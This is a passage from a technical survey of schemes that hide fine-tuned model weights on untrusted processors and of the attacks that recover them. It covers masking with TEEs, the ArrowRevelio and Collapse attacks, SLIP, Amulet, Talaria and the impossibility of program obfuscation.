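The same paper proposes a defence that changes the directions. The owner draws a set of secret multipliers, multiplies each column of W by one of them, and adds the results to get a single vector v. The owner then scales each column w_i by a secret number p_i, adds a secret multiple q_i of v, and reorders the columns. The released matrix is

W̃ = (W·D₁ + v·1ᵀ·D₂)Π.

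Here D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that hold the p's and q's, 1ᵀ is a row of ones (so v·1ᵀ has v in every column), and Π is the reordering.

This example uses the three public columns above and ignores fine-tuning. The vector v is the sum of the second and third columns, (3, 0, −3). With p = 1 and q = 2, the column (2, 1, 2) becomes (8, 1, −4). The new column is about 71 degrees from the original and about 48 degrees from each of the other two, so ArrowMatch would put it in the wrong place.

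The TEE undoes the disguise with

XW = (XW̃)·Π⁻¹·D₁⁻¹ − (Xv)·1ᵀ·D₂·D₁⁻¹.

The TEE puts the processor's results back in order, divides them by the p's, and subtracts the effect of v. For the input (1, 2, 0), the processor multiplies by the masked weights (8, 1, −4) and returns 10. The TEE multiplies the same input by v to get 3, then subtracts 2 × 3 from 10 to get 4, the correct output for the original weights (2, 1, 2).

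The correction takes little work because the TEE computes Xv once and reuses it for every column. For one token and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it takes about 12,000 multiplications and divisions, compared with nearly 17 million for the full product. On a computer with Intel's SGX and a graphics processor, the largest GPT-2 model took 6.4 seconds per input under ArrowCloak and 23.3 seconds when it ran entirely inside the TEE. Slalom, which leaves the weights unmasked, took 4.3 seconds.

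Against ArrowCloak, the ArrowMatch attack reached only 1.10 times the accuracy an adversary could get from the public weights. The masked weight columns were almost as far from their public counterparts as random columns would be. But these tests used an attack that ArrowCloak was designed to stop.

### The claim that recovery is a hard problem

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights from ArrowCloak amounts to learning with errors, the problem that MergeBarrier's designers invoked too. Because v is a combination of W's own columns, one secret matrix S undoes the entire disguise, and W = W̃S. Calling the public weights W_pre, they wrote

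W_pre = W̃S + (W_pre − W).

The adversary knows W_pre and W̃ but not S, and the small change made by fine-tuning plays the part of the error.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found several faults in this argument. Proving that ArrowCloak is hard to break requires showing that anyone who can break it could also solve learning with errors. Wang and colleagues showed only that ArrowCloak's equation has a similar form, as do many easy problems, such as fitting a line through noisy measurements. Standard learning with errors also requires random, independent numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed modulus, while ArrowCloak's matrices all depend on the same private weights. The conversion to whole numbers is also wrong, because it multiplies one side of the equation by an extra factor.

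To support their claim, Wang and colleagues checked that the fine-tuning changes follow a bell curve and are large enough after conversion to whole numbers. The size requirement is easy to meet because the owner chooses the factor by which the conversion multiplies every number. Liu and colleagues found that the changes in most of their models did not follow a bell curve. The changes in BERT-Base did, but the attack described next still recovered every column's position.

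### Removing the shared direction (ArrowRevelio)

A faulty proof doesn't make a scheme breakable, so Liu and colleagues also looked for an attack. The masks that ArrowCloak adds to the columns have different sizes but all lie along the same line, the direction of v. Together they form a matrix of rank 1, and reordering the columns doesn't hide it. The attack, which they published in August 2026 under the name ArrowRevelio, works in four steps:

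1. Subtract the average column from every disguised column, and use the SVD to find the direction in which the results vary most. This is the direction of v.
2. Remove that direction from all the disguised and public columns.
3. Pair each disguised column with a public one, choosing the one-to-one pairing whose directions agree best overall.
4. For each pair, estimate the scale and the amount of mask, then subtract the mask and divide by the scale.

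In the example, v lies along (1, 0, −1). Removing the component along v from (8, 1, −4) leaves (2, 1, 2), which points in exactly the same direction as the matching public column. The adversary then solves (8, 1, −4) = p(2, 1, 2) + b(1, 0, −1) for p and b, finds p = 1 and b = 6, and recovers the column.

The direction of v is easy to find because v is a sum of hundreds of columns and is usually much longer than any of them. Liu and colleagues estimated the direction to within 0.032 degrees in every layer they checked, using the random numbers from ArrowCloak's published code. Smaller masks would stand out less, but they would also turn the columns less and make ArrowMatch more effective.

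The adversary needs the exact public model that the owner started from, the architecture and one disguised copy. They don't need to query the model, have task data or break into the TEE. The table gives the results for four of the six models tested.

| Model and task | Columns matched | Original's score | Rebuilt model's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, photographs in 100 classes | 99.95% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 94.4% |
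| BERT-Base, film reviews | 100% | 91.6% | 91.9% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 100% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 97.9% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 99.92% | 89.6% | 87.6% | 98.4% |

For the medical images, the score measures overlap with the correct outline. The other two models were fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. The attack matched all their columns, but the images from the rebuilt models were less exact. In the examples shown, these images kept the main subject but differed in details such as accessories and backgrounds. The complete attack on BERT-Base took 11.5 seconds.

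Liu and colleagues did not report the errors in individual weights, so it isn't clear whether the rebuilt matrices are accurate enough to win the weight-recovery game with a threshold of 0.001. Step 4 also loses some information because it can't separate the mask from any change that fine-tuning made in the same direction, but this matters little because the mask takes up only one direction out of 768.

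The wrong public model is almost useless to an adversary. Liu and colleagues tried the attack on GPT-2 using a model with the same architecture that had been pretrained separately. The attack matched 0.09% of the columns, and the rebuilt model scored 52% on a test with two possible answers. An adversary can detect a wrong base without knowing the private weights, because the best match for each disguised column is barely better than the second best, whereas the right base gives one clearly best match. The adversary can therefore try several public models and keep the one that gives the clearest matches.

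### More mask directions

ArrowCloak could use several mask directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base, whose weight matrices mostly have columns of 768 entries. They compared the TEE's extra arithmetic with the computation needed to run all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

| Mask directions | Rebuilt model agrees with original | TEE's extra arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
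| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

Even with 512 directions, the attack found the right position for 99.98% of the columns. It failed to rebuild a useful model because the masks covered two thirds of the space, and the adversary couldn't tell what the private columns looked like there. The rebuilt model's 48% agreement on a test with two answers was no better than chance. But with that many directions, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the fast processor, so the owner might as well keep the weights inside.

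Saini and colleagues exploited a similar weakness in their attack on reused noise. In both cases, the designer reduces the TEE's work by building many masks from a few secret vectors, and the adversary finds those vectors by looking at many masks together.

### Four building blocks

Zhou and colleagues published a broader analysis in September 2026, arguing that most low-overhead disguises use only four operations: adding a sparse mask S, adding a low-rank mask L, scaling the columns with a diagonal matrix D, and reordering them with a permutation Π. All four appeared in the previous section's comparison of overhead.

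Two of the schemes studied use sparse masks, which change a small share of the weights. NNSplitter alters about 0.002% of them and keeps the true values in the TEE. Magnitude does something similar with about 1% of the weights, chosen from the largest.

LoRO uses a low-rank mask, built from two thin matrices, that changes every entry of the weight matrix. Xiong et al. reported that an adversary trying to steal a LoRO-protected model reached 0.94 times the accuracy of their baseline, compared with at least 3.37 times under earlier schemes.

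| Scheme | Operations | Released weights | Secrets change over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | W + S | No |
| Magnitude | Sparse mask | W + S | No |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | W + L | Yes |
| TransLinkGuard | Reordering | WΠ | No |
| Soter | Scaling | WD | Yes |
| TSQP | Scaling | WD | No |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling, reordering | (W + L)DΠ | Yes |

ArrowCloak fits the last row because its formula equals (W + L)D₁Π when L = v·1ᵀ·D₂·D₁⁻¹, a matrix of rank 1. The table covers only what each scheme does to a weight matrix, so it leaves out other protections, such as the layers that Soter keeps in the TEE.

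### Why every combination has the same form

A designer might hope to get a stronger disguise by applying these operations many times in a clever order. Zhou and colleagues proved that this always gives a matrix of the form

(W + S + L)DΠ.

The proof moves the operations past one another until they are in this order. It uses a few simple facts:

- Two scalings in a row are equal to one scaling, and two reorderings are equal to one reordering.
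- Scaling and reordering can change places if the scaling factors move with their columns. Swapping two columns and then doubling the first is the same as doubling the second and then swapping them.
- Scaling or reordering the columns of a sparse mask gives another sparse mask, and the same is true of a low-rank mask.
- The sum of two sparse masks is still fairly sparse, and the rank of the sum of two low-rank masks is at most the sum of their ranks.

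For example, suppose an owner adds a sparse mask S, reorders the columns, adds a low-rank mask L, and scales the result. The released matrix is

((W + S)Π + L)D = WΠD + SΠD + LD.

Let D′ be the scaling D with its factors reordered so that ΠD = D′Π. The right side then equals (W + S + LΠ⁻¹)D′Π, which has the required form because LΠ⁻¹ is L with its columns reordered.

The argument works only if the number of operations is limited, because fifty masks of rank 2 can add up to a mask of rank 100, which takes the TEE fifty times as much work to remove as one rank-2 mask. The argument also assumes that all the scaling and reordering applies to the same side of the matrix. A scheme that mixes rows and columns can fall outside this form, and Zhou and colleagues use this in their own proposal.

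### Collapse: aligning, unmasking and matching

An attack on the general form has to deal with all four operations at once. Zhou and colleagues, who call their attack Collapse, assume that the TEE changes L, D and Π from time to time but keeps S the same, and that the adversary records the disguised matrix after each change. Each recording, or view, is a disguised version of the same W. The restored outputs stay inside the TEE, so the adversary can't find W by solving equations between a layer's inputs and outputs.

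In the first stage, the adversary works out which columns in different views came from the same original column. The adversary places k columns from one view beside k from another and computes the rank of the combined matrix. If both groups came from the same k original columns, the rank is k + 2r, where r is the rank of each low-rank mask. Each mismatched column raises the rank by 1, until it reaches the maximum of 2k. With k = 32 and r = 2, a perfect match gives a rank of 36, one mismatch gives 37, and two unrelated groups give 64.

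The adversary starts with two random groups that share a few columns and swaps columns one at a time, keeping the swaps that improve the match. When the groups match perfectly, the adversary removes one column from each to find which pairs belong together, then extends the pairing to the rest of the matrix in the same way. All the views now have a common column order, but it is not yet the original order.

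The second stage removes the low-rank masks. Suppose the hidden column is (2, 1, 2). In the first view, a mask along the first axis changes it to (7, 1, 2). In the second view, a mask along the second axis is added and the result is doubled, giving (4, −6, 4). The third entry is unmasked in both views, so the adversary can compare its two values, 2 and 4, to find that the second view is scaled by two, then halve that view to get (2, −3, 2). Taking the first entry from the halved view and the other two from the first view gives (2, 1, 2).

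In a real matrix, the masks lie in unknown directions. To find them, the adversary takes two views and picks two separate groups of columns that share only the mask directions. Each set of mask directions requires its own pair of views, so this stage uses four views. Removing the masks leaves (W + S)D, with the columns in the order of one of the views.

In the third stage, the adversary puts each column back in its original position by comparing its direction with those of the public model's columns, as in ArrowMatch. This still works because a sparse mask barely changes a column's direction. The entries that differ most from the public weights, after allowing for scale, are probably the ones that the mask changed. The adversary replaces them with the public values, corrects the column lengths, and fine-tunes the model on at most 1% of the task data, which is about 3,900 sentence pairs for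 MNLI.

Changing the secrets often therefore helps the adversary, because each change provides another view. If the owner never changed them, Collapse would not have the four views it needs, but ArrowRevelio needs only one. Changing the sparse mask as well may not protect the weights either. Zhou and colleagues describe a version of the attack for that case, although they report no experiment with it.

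### Results by model and scheme

Zhou and colleagues attacked five of the seven schemes, all but Soter and Magnitude, as well as the combination of all four operations. They used ViT-Base, BERT-Base and two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. The table shows the accuracy of the adversary's model. For the three language models, this is the average over MNLI, SST-2 and QNLI, which tests whether a passage answers a question.

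| Protection | ViT-Base | BERT-Base | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 90.3% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| LoRO | 90.4% | 89.5% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| TSQP | 89.4% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 93.4% |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.3% | 89.6% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| ArrowCloak | 89.8% | 88.9% | 89.7% | 92.5% |
| All four operations | 90.6% | 89.0% | 88.5% | 92.1% |
| No protection | 90.4% | 89.4% | 90.2% | 93.9% |
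| Public weights only | 68.4% | 55.8% | 59.9% | 69.8% |

In every row, the adversary did nearly as well as someone with the unprotected model. The choice of scheme made almost no difference, and combining all four operations gave little more protection than using one. These figures come from single runs, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues also checked each stage of the attack on BERT-Base, because the high accuracy could in principle have come from the final fine-tuning. The attack aligned all the columns, recovered the low-rank mask with 99.97% similarity, fully restored the original order, and identified over 99% of the entries that the sparse mask had changed.

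The largest model has 1.5 billion weights, and all the tasks require a label rather than free text. The algebra does not depend on the task, but a model that generates long answers may be more sensitive to small errors in its weights.

### Success within five percentage points

Collapse's designers define it as successful if the adversary's model comes within five percentage points of the original's accuracy on the task. In the game they define around this test, the adversary receives the public model, the disguised weights from a stated number of views, the data that passes through the untrusted processor, and a limited amount of task data, and must produce a model that passes.

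This is the surrogate-model goal from the start of the report, so a model with shuffled neurons would meet it even though it fails the weight-recovery game. Collapse replaces the entries hidden by the sparse mask with public values and then trains them, so it never calculates the owner's values. An NNSplitter owner who wanted only to keep those exact values secret might say the scheme had worked, even though the adversary would still have a model that does the same job.

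Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of protection when the task is easy. Fine-tuning the public model on 1% of the data might bring it within five points of the original's accuracy. The adversary would then win without using the disguised weights, and even a model that ran entirely inside a TEE would fail the test. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the public weights alone fell at least 17 points short, so this problem didn't arise. An owner who uses the test needs to measure that gap first.

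### Mixing columns and rows

All four operations leave each column's direction mostly visible, so Zhou and colleagues propose two more. One replaces each pair of columns with two combinations of them. With the columns (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, −2), the owner might release their sum, (3, 3, 0), and the first plus twice the second, (4, 5, −2). The sum points 45 degrees away from both originals. If the processor returns y₁ and y₂ for the released columns, the TEE recovers the original outputs as 2y₁ − y₂ and y₂ − y₁.

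The other operation mixes the rows in the same way, and the TEE mixes the input to match. Writing M₁ for the matrix that mixes the input and M₂ for the one that mixes the columns, the processor receives XM₁ and

M₁⁻¹(W + S + L)M₂.

M₁ and its inverse cancel in the product, and the TEE removes M₂ afterwards. Each mixing matrix and its inverse have only two nonzero entries per row, so they add little computation. One block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 under ArrowCloak.

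Against this construction, Collapse did no better on average than fine-tuning the public weights, but its results varied considerably. The adversary reached only 0.78 times the accuracy available from the public weights for ViT-Base, and 1.31 times for the smaller Qwen model on SST-2. An adversary who does worse with the disguised weights can ignore them and fine-tune the public ones instead. Counting those cases as 1 raises the average ratio from 1.00 to about 1.06.

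Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse without adapting it to the new mixing. They acknowledge this, leave adapted attacks to future work, and claim no formal guarantee. The public model may still help an adversary who does adapt the attack. GroupCover, an earlier and slower scheme, also mixes columns, but it groups them by similarity, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the public weights may help an adversary guess the groups. Random pairs avoid that clue, but a matrix with 768 columns has only 294,528 possible pairs, few enough to check one by one if the owner mixes only columns. Mixing the rows too prevents this simple search. It is unknown whether it prevents a better one, and ArrowCloak had equally good results against ArrowMatch a year before ArrowRevelio.

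If an owner trains a model from scratch and never publishes a related one, an adversary has no public base model to work from. Wang and colleagues suggest that even the simpler disguises may be viable in that case, but they didn't test this. The adversary could still align the views and remove the low-rank masks, since those stages of Collapse don't use a public model. They would then have the columns in an unknown order and at unknown scales, and would need another way to fit the layers together.

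## Split models with security proofs (SLIP and Amulet)

Designers mostly tested the disguises in the last two sections against attacks they knew about. SLIP and Amulet instead come with mathematical security proofs. A proof covers only a specific adversary with access to specific information, and it can rest on an unproven assumption about the model.

### Splitting a matrix by size (SLIP)

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) divides important weight matrices between a trusted machine, such as the owner's server or a TEE, and the customer's device. It uses the singular value decomposition (SVD) to break each matrix into rank-1 pieces. The trusted machine keeps the few largest pieces, and the device gets the sum of the rest.

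For example, let W have rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Its larger piece has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and its smaller piece has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the input (5, 1), the trusted machine computes (12, 12) and the device computes (4, −4). The sum is (16, 8), the same output W would give.

A device that saw enough of a layer's inputs and results could find W by solving linear equations. The trusted machine therefore masks the input. Both machines use whole numbers modulo a large prime p, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 101, the steps are:

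1. Before inference, the trusted machine draws a random mask, here (98, 40), and multiplies it by the device's matrix to get (58, 43).
2. It adds the mask to the input (5, 1) and sends the result, (2, 41), to the device.
3. The device multiplies this by its matrix and returns (62, 39).
4. The trusted machine subtracts (58, 43) and gets (4, 97). Modulo 101, 97 is the same as −4, so this is the device's share, (4, −4).
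5. The trusted machine adds its own share, (12, 12), and applies the activation.

Each entry of the mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Whatever the input was, the device is as likely to receive (2, 41) as any other pair. The message therefore reveals nothing about the input, provided the trusted machine never reuses the mask.

### What the theorems cover

Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, a companion paper from an overlapping team, define five properties:

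- **Correctness:** if both machines follow the protocol, the output equals the original model's.
- **Efficiency:** during inference, the trusted machine does at most a small share, such as 10%, of the work of running the whole model.
- **Security:** a simulator that knows only the input, the final output and the device's share of the weights can produce fake messages that no efficient test can tell from the real ones.
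- **Integrity:** a cheating device has at most a small probability t of getting a wrong output accepted.
- **Safety:** anyone who can build a good copy of the model from the device's share and the model's answers could do about as well from the answers alone.

Their first theorem is that, when a network has only ordinary layers and all of them are split, the protocol is correct and secure against a device that follows the rules but studies everything it sees. The proof replaces each masked message with random numbers that have the same distribution. It doesn't rely on any problem being hard to solve, so extra computing power doesn't help the adversary.

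The theorem doesn't show that keeping part of the model hidden protects it. The theorem would hold even if the owner gave the device all of W, because the simulator also receives the device's share. A proof of protection would also have to show that the split is safe, which neither paper does. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that every large language model has a safe split.

The 2024 design also differs from the one in the theorem because it splits only some layers. The device runs the others alone, so it needs their true inputs. If the machines share layer 2 but the device runs layers 1 and 3, the device has layer 2's exact input and output and can solve for its weights. Splitting several consecutive layers is safer, but the device still has the exact input and output of the group, which is a smaller network to attack than the complete model.

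### Catching a device that cheats

A malicious device could return wrong results and watch how the final output changes. To detect this, the trusted machine draws a secret vector z in advance, multiplies it by the device's matrix, and stores the result. In the example, z = (3, 5) gives (99, 2). The trusted machine then multiplies z by the device's answer, (62, 39), and the stored result by the message it sent, (2, 41). Both products are 78 modulo 101, so the answer passes.

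A wrong answer passes one such check with probability 1/p. With s secret vectors and L layers, the probability of accepting a wrong output is at most L/pˢ. For 224 layers, two vectors and a prime p near 2³¹, this bound is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Jain and colleagues state this bound incorrectly, as the probability that the output is wrong given that the trusted machine accepted it. If a device always cheats, nearly every accepted output is wrong, so that probability is close to 1. Their proof still establishes the bound above, which is the one an owner needs.

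### How useful the exposed part is

The evidence for safety comes from experiments on Llama-2-7B, Phi-2 and the smallest GPT-2. Refael and colleagues found that removing fewer than ten pieces from one layer could raise perplexity from about 10 to several thousand. They then tried to repair Phi-2 by fine-tuning the exposed part with LoRA on a public instruction dataset. Splits that left 92% to 97.5% of the computation on the device resisted repair, but some splits that exposed more of the model did not.

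Damage that greatly reduces a model's quality can still be easy to repair. In the 2-by-2 example, the device can work out everything about the hidden piece except its size. The pieces of an SVD are at right angles to one another, and the device's piece uses only the direction (1, −1), so the hidden one must use (1, 1). One known output of the layer would then reveal the size. Refael and colleagues prove that, for this reason, hiding a single piece is never enough, and they require at least two.

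The same argument applies to larger splits. Suppose the owner hides the k largest pieces of a full-rank square matrix. The device can find the k missing directions among the rows and among the columns, which leaves only a k × k grid of unknown numbers. For k = 50 and a matrix of side 4,096, that is 2,500 unknowns instead of 16.8 million. This count assumes that the published numbers are precise enough to reveal the missing directions. An adversary could then train only those 2,500 numbers per matrix, which is a more targeted attack than the general fine-tuning in the paper.

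If the owner started from a public base model, the adversary could also try the base model's largest pieces as substitutes. Fine-tuning also repaired much of the damage in LoREnc, which similarly withholds the largest pieces.

### What SLIP costs

The masks cancel exactly, so Refael and colleagues claim that SLIP loses no accuracy. Any rounding needed to convert the model's numbers to integers could still reduce accuracy.

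SLIP calculated its speed rather than measuring it. It treated Llama 2 as 224 plain layers, split 70 of them with 50 hidden pieces each, and assumed an input of 32 tokens. The estimated total was 222 milliseconds, with 150 on the device, 71 on the network and less than 1 on the trusted server, which would do 1.5% of the arithmetic.

The network estimate is far too low. The paper's formula and settings imply that the machines exchange about 18.5 million numbers, or 74 megabytes, which takes about three seconds at the assumed 25 megabytes per second. The estimate also counts the 35-millisecond network delay only once, but the machines have to take turns at each of the 70 split layers, which adds at least another 2.4 seconds. A TEE in the same device would avoid most of this delay.

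The 1.5% figure also leaves out the work of multiplying each fresh mask by the device's matrix, which is the dense-mask dilemma again. SLIP still does this work, but before inference, so the definition of efficiency doesn't count it.

The latency calculation appears to avoid this work by building each mask from 50 stored noise vectors. But 50 vectors cannot span a 4,096-dimensional space, so the theorem would no longer apply. Saini and colleagues exploited this kind of reuse in their attack on TransLinkGuard, though they didn't test SLIP.

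### Masks that cancel between layers (Amulet)

Amulet, which Mao and colleagues published in December 2025, puts the whole model on the untrusted processor in disguised form. The TEE masks the input and unmasks the answer, so each inference needs only two exchanges between the TEE and the processor, however many layers the model has.

For a layer that computes XW, the TEE draws random invertible matrices P, Q₀ and Q₁. It releases Q₀⁻¹WQ₁ in place of W and PXQ₀ in place of X. The processor multiplies them and gets

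(PXQ₀)(Q₀⁻¹WQ₁) = P(XW)Q₁.

This is the correct result with a mask on each side. The next layer's released weights begin with Q₁⁻¹, which cancels Q₁.

For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let Q₀ have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let Q₁ have rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). The released matrix has rows (−6, −2) and (11, 4). With P = 1, the input (5, 1) becomes (5, 6), and the processor computes (36, 14), which is the true result, (8, 14), multiplied by Q₁.

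Amulet avoids most of the extra computation that dense masks require because the TEE never has to restore a layer's result. SLIP adds its masks, so the trusted machine must compute each mask's effect and subtract it. Amulet instead multiplies by its masks, which the untrusted processor cancels during its normal computation. The owner's masks on the weights, Q₀ and Q₁, stay the same, while P changes with every inference.

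The customer could still try to learn the masks by choosing special inputs, such as all zeros. The TEE therefore subtracts a fresh random matrix T from each input, and the processor adds T's masked effect back after the first layer. The TEE has to compute that effect in advance, so Amulet has the overhead of dense masks for one layer.

### Activations on disguised numbers

ReLU acts on each number separately, so it would give wrong results on a mixture of several numbers. Before each ReLU, the processor replaces the mixing with a shuffle and random scaling, using conversion matrices prepared by the TEE. Suppose a hidden row is (5, −2) and the secret multipliers are 2 and 3. The processor gets 10, 15, −4 and −6 in a random order. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, and the processor converts the result back to the mixed form of (5, 0).

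The Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another. It works with ReLU because the multipliers are positive, and multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. GELU doesn't scale this way, so Amulet sets exactly one multiplier to 1 and keeps only the results computed with that multiplier. In attention layers, some of the masks cancel when the processor compares tokens, so the attention scores are correct, but the tokens are in a shuffled order.

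Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with Intel's SGX and a graphics processor. Protection slowed the GPT-2 models by a factor of about 2.9 and some image classifiers by more, but it never changed the top label. In the largest GPT-2, rounding errors in the output reached 0.017, but an extra normalisation step at the end reduced them below 0.000001. This step preserves the order of the scores but can change the probabilities a language model uses to choose words at random.

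The conversion matrices increased the size of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from 43 to 56 megabytes, and that of the larger ResNet-152 from 223 to 677. The TEE needs new random material for each inference, which took 0.72 seconds to prepare for the smallest GPT-2. It can prepare this material while the device is idle, but if every generated token counts as a new inference, 100 tokens would need 72 seconds of preparation.

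### Where Amulet's proofs fall short

Amulet's three theorems cover the first layer, the activation layers and the later linear layers. They state that the adversary's observations have zero mutual information with the hidden weights or, for the activation layers, with the hidden inputs. This means the adversary learns nothing about the hidden values from seeing the disguised ones. The adversary may choose any inputs but cannot see inside the TEE, which returns only the top label. Mao and colleagues conclude that the adversary has no more than label-only access, which is the setting of the extraction attacks described earlier.

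A masked matrix leaks some information about the original matrix W, which contradicts the proofs' claim of zero information. According to the proofs, any W could have produced a given masked matrix. Even if that were true, it wouldn't make every W equally likely. Doubling W doubles the masked matrix, so unusually large masked values are evidence of large weights. Masking also never changes a matrix's rank, which rules out any W with a different rank. These leaks may matter little in practice.

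The activation theorem has a clearer counterexample. ReLU's secret multipliers are all positive, so they never change a number's sign. In the counterexample, half of the disguised numbers are negative, so the adversary can infer that half of the original numbers were too.

The conversion matrices may reveal much more. The theorem lists them among the things the adversary sees. Each column of one of them is the Kronecker product of a column of Q⁻¹ and a column of random numbers. If those two columns are (1, −2) and (3, 4), the adversary sees (3, 4, −6, −8). The first and third entries are in the ratio 1 to −2, which gives the direction of the column of Q⁻¹. Amulet shuffles the columns of this matrix but not the entries within each column.

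The published formulas therefore let the adversary find every column of Q⁻¹ up to order and positive scale. For a weight matrix between two ReLU layers, this is enough to remove the masks on both sides. The result is the original matrix with its neurons reordered and rescaled, which works just as well. The label-only claim would then fail for any implementation that follows these formulas.

Mao and colleagues argue that the fresh random numbers in the conversion matrices prevent any leak, but they don't analyse the structure of those matrices. Their experiments measure speed, accuracy and storage, and show that the masked weights are distributed differently from the originals. They don't report trying to recover the weights, so an owner should want an independent test of a working implementation before relying on the theorems.

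### Infinitely many solutions (Talaria)

Talaria mainly serves a different purpose, hiding a customer's prompts from a cloud provider that runs the model. Huang, Zhao and colleagues, a different group from the one that wrote the phone survey, published it in March 2026 in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*. The provider keeps the weights on its own graphics processors, and the customer controls a confidential virtual machine, which is a kind of TEE. That machine masks each layer's input before sending it to the provider.

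To remove the masks later, the virtual machine needs some information about each weight matrix W. It chooses a matrix M with fewer rows than W, sends it to the provider, and gets back the product MW. Huang and colleagues argue that the customer can't recover W because infinitely many matrices give the same product.

Suppose one column of W is (2, −1, 3, 5), and M has the rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The customer learns three sums: 1, 2 and 8. Every column that fits them has the form

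(2 + t, −1 − t, 3 + t, 5 − t)

for some number t. There are infinitely many choices of t, but the customer has gone from four unknowns to one. If W has 4,096 rows and M has 4,095, the customer still has only one unknown per column, and the argument about infinitely many solutions still holds.

Other information can settle the remaining unknown, t. If the weights are whole numbers from −8 to 7, as in some 4-bit models, only seven values of t are possible. A public base model would also help, because the adversary could choose the t that brings the column closest to the matching column in the base model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quantization or other known structure could make the solution unique.

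Using fewer rows in M would hide more of W but expose more of the customer's data. Every mask is a combination of M's rows, and the provider knows M. In the example, if the provider adds the first and third entries of a masked input and subtracts the second and fourth, the mask cancels, leaving the same combination of the true input. In general, if M has d columns and m independent rows, the customer learns m numbers about each column of W, and the provider learns d − m numbers about each hidden input.

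The provider must also use the same M for every customer. Two customers with different matrices of three rows each could pool up to six equations for the four unknowns in each column.

According to the paper's appendix, a customer who could read a layer's true input and output inside the virtual machine could solve for W without using MW. Talaria prevents this by allowing only approved software in the virtual machine and checking it by attestation. The secrecy of the weights therefore depends on the TEE, not on the number of solutions.

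### Encrypted computation

Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation can hide weights without relying on a TEE or on the claim that part of a model is useless. With homomorphic encryption, the owner could encrypt the weights and let the customer compute on them. The answers would also be encrypted, so the owner would have to decrypt each one.

Multi-party computation splits each weight into random-looking shares held by different machines. For example, a weight of 5 could be split into 42 on one machine and 64 on another, which add up to 5 modulo 101. The machines exchange masked messages to run the model, and neither learns the weight unless they pool their shares. The owner has to keep at least one share from the customer and take part in every inference. Refael and colleagues say that designers of such systems have mostly aimed to protect users' data, and haven't tried to run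 most of the computation on the cheaper machine.

Both methods are still slow for language models. According to its title, PUMA, one of the protocols that Yang and colleagues cite, runs a 7-billion-weight Llama model in five minutes. Even if that were enough time for 100 tokens, each token would take three seconds, about 100 times as long as an unprotected Llama-3-8B took in the TaylorMLP tests.

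## Program obfuscation and permission to run (OML)

Most of the schemes in the last four sections keep a secret in a TEE or on the owner's server. An owner who wants to release a file that runs on any computer without a server has to hide the weights in the file itself. Cryptographers study this problem as program obfuscation. An obfuscator turns a program into another that computes the same function but is, in some precise sense, unintelligible.

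### The virtual black box

Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing except its answers. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, call this a virtual black box. They treat a program as a circuit C, built from AND, OR and NOT gates, and set three conditions for an obfuscator O:

1. O(C) computes the same function as C.
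2. O(C) is at most polynomially larger than C.
3. For every efficient adversary A who reads O(C) and outputs one bit, there is an efficient simulator S who can only query C and outputs 1 with almost the same probability.

In symbols, the third condition is

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[Sᶜ = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount,

where Sᶜ means S with query access to C. The bit can answer any yes-or-no question about the program, such as whether its first weight is positive.

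The definition limits the adversary's output to one bit because a more general version would fail. An adversary that could output anything could output O(C), a working copy of the program, which a simulator that can only query the program usually can't produce.

A virtual black box would keep a model as secret as an API does, without the owner having to run a server. Customers could still try to extract or distil the model from its answers, but reading the file wouldn't help them.

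### Why no obfuscator works for every program

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet this definition for all programs. Their counterexample starts with two programs that share two secret random strings, α and β, each k bits long. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and a string of zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

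An adversary who has obfuscated copies of both programs can run D on C and get 1, without understanding either. Someone who can only query them will almost certainly see only zeros. With k = 128, a billion billion queries have about a 3 × 10⁻²¹ chance of producing a nonzero answer.

If we replace C with a program Z that always outputs zeros, the person with query access can't tell the difference, but the adversary can, because running D on Z gives 0 (unless β is all zeros). The adversary's bit therefore depends on something that no simulator can find out, which violates the third condition. The proof works because a program's code, however scrambled, can serve as input to another program, while a list of its answers cannot.

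Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program with a switch that selects between them. The adversary splits the obfuscated program into its two halves and feeds one to the other. This can fail for circuits, which accept only inputs of a fixed length, because the half to be fed in may be too long. Barak and colleagues solve this by changing D so that the adversary can use it to test circuits larger than D's input. This step requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An efficient obfuscator would itself provide one-way functions, so efficient obfuscators of this kind cannot exist, even without a separate assumption that one-way functions do.

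The complete result shows that, for some programs, anyone who has any equivalent program can reconstruct the entire original source code, although queries alone don't reveal even one chosen bit of it. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or the program it produces is allowed small errors.

### What this implies for neural networks

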